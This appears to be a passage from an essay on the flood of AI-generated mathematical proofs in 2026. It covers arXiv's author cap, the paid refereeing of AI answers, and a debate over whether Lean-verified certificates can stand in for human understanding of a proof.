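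Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, the preprint server where mathematicians post papers before journals review them, has limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope.

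Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. A cap per author can't hold down the total if more people submit, and it applies equally to careful and careless papers. The cap also didn't affect OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, because the company posted them elsewhere.

First Proof pays referees to grade AI answers. For the second batch, 30 referees met at Harvard for two days and did work that normally takes half a year or more, Howlett reports. Grading took about a day and a half of expert time for each of the 39 answers. Foundations and AI companies, including Anthropic, funded the work, which Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called "kind of a painful, thankless task". Payment makes this grading possible but doesn't increase the number of specialists who can do it.

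In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a website where mathematicians could publicly examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. A public record of objections would spare later readers from repeating the same checks.

### What reading is for

A reader who wants to know only whether a theorem is true can stop at a matching certificate. Several mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers think this misses the point of a proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to the argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979 that a theorem becomes credible when people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work. This process depends on human attention, which is scarce. They call the October release "industrial pollution" because it floods the literature with proofs nobody has examined.

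De Toffoli and Duede give a different reason. An intelligible proof lets a person check a theorem, at least in principle, without trusting anyone else's word. It also contains ideas that mathematicians can discuss and use elsewhere. A proof that nobody can follow offers neither benefit, even if a computer has accepted every line.

In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman takes a less absolute position. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean can fill the skeptic's role, but then nobody's intuition improves. He illustrates what a human skeptic gains with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points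 will fail, and will see from the attempt why two is the most.

The strongest reply starts from the definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago, which Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. A proof is a list of formal statements in which each statement *B* is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". The definition doesn't mention a reader. Nesterov calls the idea that mathematicians ever worked this way a convenient lie, since he knows of nobody who has submitted a paper written strictly in Hilbert's system. Lean's rules differ from Hilbert's, but its proofs do spell out every inference, so they come closer to meeting his definition than most published proofs do.

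People who find a formal check sufficient can also answer the objection that they are relying on authority. A mathematician who cites a published theorem without checking it trusts the author and, usually, a single referee who skipped the parts that looked plausible. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. A person who relies on Lean trusts a small program, called a kernel, that anyone can inspect and rerun, and can compare its result with those of other kernels.

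Requiring a human reader would also rule out theorems that are very well checked. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 600 days to finish it. The independent kernels' verdicts are far stronger evidence that the proof is correct than one person's reading would be.

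This reply succeeds on the question of truth. It also weakens DeMillo and Lipton's complaint about attention, at least for certified results, because a matching certificate spares readers from looking for errors. Their complaint is stronger against the many October results that lack one. Knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable in itself, as Idrissi says, even when the proof is long and ugly. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

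But a certificate does not explain why a theorem is true, and many mathematicians regard explanation as their main work. *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) reports that almost 5,000 of them, including 25 Fields Medal winners, have signed a declaration that calls solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The idea is older than AI proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the geometer Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Idrissi says that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but would not consider the work done until he understood the answer.

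Litt reaches a similar view without treating machine proofs as a threat. In Scientific American, he imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AI. Mathematicians who walked in could never prove anything new, but he thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he says, because the job is already to try to understand things.

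Correctness would no longer help readers choose a book in such a library, so they would choose by what they hoped to learn. Good explanations would also become more valuable. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which gives the findings of 32 mathematicians who met in October, recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It also says that authors remain responsible for what they publish, even after formal or AI-based checking.
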